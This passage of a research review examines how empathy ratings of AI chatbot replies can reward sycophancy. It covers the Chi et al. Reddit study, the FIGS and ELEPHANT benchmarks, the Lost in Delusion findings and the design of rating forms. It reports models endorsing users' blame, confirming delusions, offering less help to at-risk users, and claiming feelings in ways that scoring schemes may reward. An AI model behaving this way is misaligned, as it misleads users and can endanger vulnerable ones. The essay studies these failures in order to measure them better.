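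Chi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 answer nearly 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. Two LLM judges scored the replies on nine behaviours, which fell into three groups. "Soothe" means comforting and validating the user, "Reframe" means offering another way to see the situation, and "Endorse" means agreeing with the user's view of motives or blame, or intensifying the emotion.

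Soothe and Endorse were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. The scoring rules encouraged this result by telling the judges to ignore facts and blame when they scored validation. But if GPT-5.6 had always comforted people by agreeing with them, the two scores would have risen together anyway. The instructions also changed them separately:

| Change from the uninstructed replies, in standard deviations | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
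|---|---|---|---|
| As a friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| As a therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

The therapist replies were more comforting than the uninstructed ones and endorsed less. A developer could therefore increase warmth without increasing endorsement, at least in a first reply.

Ordinary readers did not seem to notice the difference. In a further study, 94 adults rated the replies' helpfulness from 0 to 4 without knowing which instructions had produced them. Friend replies averaged 2.87 and therapist replies 2.78. The participants also looked for each of the nine behaviours, with about three people judging each reply. Two clinically trained raters had both marked 30 instances of endorsement, and in 18 of these, most of the participants who judged the reply spotted it too.

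Chi and colleagues call this a blind spot. The evidence is only suggestive, because the friend replies scored just 0.3 or so standard deviations higher on endorsement than the therapist replies, a difference so small that even raters who liked endorsement might show no clear preference. The trained raters also rated endorsement less consistently, with a weighted kappa of 0.40 compared with 0.80 for Soothe.

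The FIGS benchmark, which scores sycophancy and acknowledgment of the user separately, is closer to the daughter's example. Pulipaka and colleagues had a model write two replies to each of 50 personal questions, with the same warm opening and reasoning but different conclusions. One question came from a parent who wouldn't let the grandparents hold a newborn because they had refused flu shots, but gave priority to relatives who had tried to get one. One reply accepted the health concern but advised a single rule for everyone. The other called the user an incredible parent and the grandparents selfish.

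The FIGS judge marked 96 per cent of the endorsing conclusions as sycophantic and none of the justified ones. ELEPHANT, an earlier benchmark, treats emotional validation as one sign of sycophancy, and its validation score flagged 96 per cent of the endorsing conclusions and 100 per cent of the justified ones. A developer who trained a model to lower that score would mainly teach it to stop acknowledging feelings.

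To see where this would lead, Pulipaka and colleagues had a model answer 200 questions without sympathy. ELEPHANT's validation score flagged only 2.5 per cent of the replies, and the FIGS judge rated only 6.5 per cent as sycophantic. But 56.5 per cent failed to acknowledge the user properly. One user, shocked to discover an affectionate email exchange in a dead relative's account, received a list of orders.

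The 50 pairs were fairly easy to tell apart because the endorsing replies also contained lavish praise. An endorsement like "You were right to keep him away" is subtler. The test also shows only that an LLM judge with detailed rules can separate warmth from endorsement. Human raters answering a single empathy question might still combine the two in their ratings.

### When the user's premise is a delusion

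The distinction between understanding and agreement matters most when the user's beliefs are dangerous. In *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026), a language model played 30 people whose distress grew until they spoke of harming themselves or others. It played each person both with and without a delusion, such as believing that the chatbot was a god. Clinicians try to acknowledge a delusional person's fear without confirming the delusion.

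Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5 per cent of replies, but the four open-weight models did so in 41 to 61 per cent. Some of the open-weight models were also less likely to direct users to help when the users had a delusion. In the most dangerous phase, OLMo-3-7B directed users to help in 37.2 per cent of replies to those without a delusion and 8.3 per cent of replies to those with one. Yet when asked to assess the user's distress, the models recognised it about equally well in both cases.

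Aquilina and colleagues attribute this failure to accepting the user's premises. In conversations with a delusion, longer runs of unchallenged premises went with fewer attempts to direct the user to help (r = −0.44), whereas in those without one, they went with slightly more (r = 0.26). Runs of emotional validation went with fewer attempts in both versions, to about the same extent. Validation therefore can't explain why delusions made the models less safe, but a model that keeps comforting someone may still never suggest help.

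These are correlations in simulated conversations, and weaker models may both accept more premises and offer less help. GPT-5.5's results are better evidence that a model can be safe without being cold. It rarely confirmed delusions and was less dismissive of users' emotions than Claude Haiku 4.5.

In conversations involving a delusion, 73 to 81 per cent of the open-weight models' validating replies also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm. A rater who looked only for validation would give those replies credit, so a harmful reply could easily receive a good empathy rating.

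Trained annotators agreed much more closely on whether a reply confirmed a delusion (an alpha of 0.77) than on whether it validated emotions (0.40). In the Reddit study by Chi and colleagues, however, raters found endorsement harder to judge than comfort. The results probably differ because a delusion is plainly false, while nobody reading a Reddit post can be sure who was at fault.

### Is "I feel your pain" a false statement?

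A warm reply can raise a question of honesty even if it doesn't endorse anything the user said. While "You must be in pain" is a guess about the user, "I feel your pain", taken literally, is a claim about the model, and it is false if the model has no feelings.

Nobody can yet determine whether a model feels anything, but researchers could test whether it contradicts itself. A model does so if it consistently says it has no feelings when asked neutrally, then tells the daughter that its heart aches for her. By the MASK benchmark's definition, though, it has lied only if it is trying to make her believe that its heart aches. The neutral answer is also weak evidence of what the model believes, because developers can train a model to deny feelings as easily as to claim them.

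The best defence of the phrase is that it's an idiom. People write "I feel your pain" without feeling pain themselves, and readers take it as sympathy. Most of the chatbot users Cao and colleagues interviewed seem not to have been misled, since they found chatbots empathetic without believing a chatbot could share their emotions.

A critic can answer that other users may take the phrase more literally. Participants in Liu and colleagues' live conversations gave chatbots middling scores for "genuine empathy", so at least some probably took the sympathy as more than a figure of speech. The phrase also works between people partly because the speaker could have felt something. Someone who confides in a chatbot instead of a friend because it seems to care may be relying on the literal meaning.

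The critic has the stronger case, mainly because the phrase is easy to replace. "That sounds painful" acknowledges the same feeling without making a claim about the model.

Developers might still keep the phrase if it raised ratings. Some scoring schemes reward claims of feeling by design. EPITOME, for example, gives "I feel really sad for you" its top score for emotional reaction, so a model trained on that score would learn to claim feelings. The effect on human ratings is less clear. Concannon and Tomalin expect claims to human experience to lower perceived empathy. Cheng and colleagues tested a warm style that combined emotion and personal connection with informality, so their results can't isolate the effect of claiming a feeling. A direct test would give people the same reply with "I feel your pain", "That sounds painful" or neither, and tell them an AI wrote it.

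### What a rating form would have to ask

If a form asks only how empathetic a reply is, each rater has to decide whether agreement counts. Separate questions would take that decision away from them:

- Which of the user's feelings does the reply recognise, and does it describe them accurately?
- Does the reply say or assume that someone was right or wrong, or present a guess about motives as fact?
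- If so, does the user's account give good enough grounds for it?
- Does the reply claim feelings or experiences of its own?

The form includes the question about grounds because agreement is sometimes deserved. If the brother had stolen from their father and threatened the daughter, "You were right to keep him away" could be sound advice. A form that penalised all agreement would train the model to contradict her. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose a similar rule in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. They call a reply sycophantic only if the user signals a belief or wish, the reply moves towards it, and the reply becomes less sound as a result, for instance by leaving a doubtful premise unexamined. They don't count warmth alone as sycophancy. They have tried the rule on only 48 examples, so it needs a larger test.

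Adding the answers into one score could still reward unsupported agreement. Suppose a reply earns up to 5 points for recognising feelings and loses 1 for an unsupported endorsement. A very warm reply endorsing the ban could then score 4, while a plainer reply questioning it scored 3. It would be safer to discard replies with unsupported endorsements first, then compare the rest on how well they recognise feelings.

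Even then, raters who like agreement might see more understanding in replies that lean towards the user's view. Developers can prevent this by comparing only replies that reach the same conclusion. In the daughter's case, they would pair the warm and cold replies that question the ban and ask raters which shows more understanding. Neither reply agrees with her, so a preference for agreement couldn't affect the choice. Someone would have to check that the warm reply hadn't softened the conclusion.

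Different people should answer different questions. The daughter is the best judge of whether she felt understood, but a poor judge of whether a reply took her side too quickly. Untrained outsiders may not be much better at judging this, since those in the study by Chi and colleagues missed 12 of 30 endorsements even when the form asked about them. Trained raters or a well-tested LLM judge could assess whether a reply took her side too quickly, with "can't tell" as an option.

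They would also need to see more than the first reply. In FIGS, 94 per cent of the sycophantic failures the judge identified came after that reply, often when the user pressed the point without offering new evidence. No form can show from one conversation whether the model would have sided with the brother if he had written first. To find out, developers have to give the model his account as well and compare the two answers.

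Some effects of agreement appear only later. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that when raters reward affirmation, models learn to confuse support with endorsement. They want developers to also measure delayed outcomes, such as regret and progress towards the user's goals. For example, a developer could ask the daughter a month after the funeral whether the advice had helped and if she regretted following it. Her answer would be hard to use for training, because it would arrive late and depend on much besides the chatbot. But if people often regretted following the replies they had rated most empathetic, the developer would have good reason to stop training on those ratings alone.
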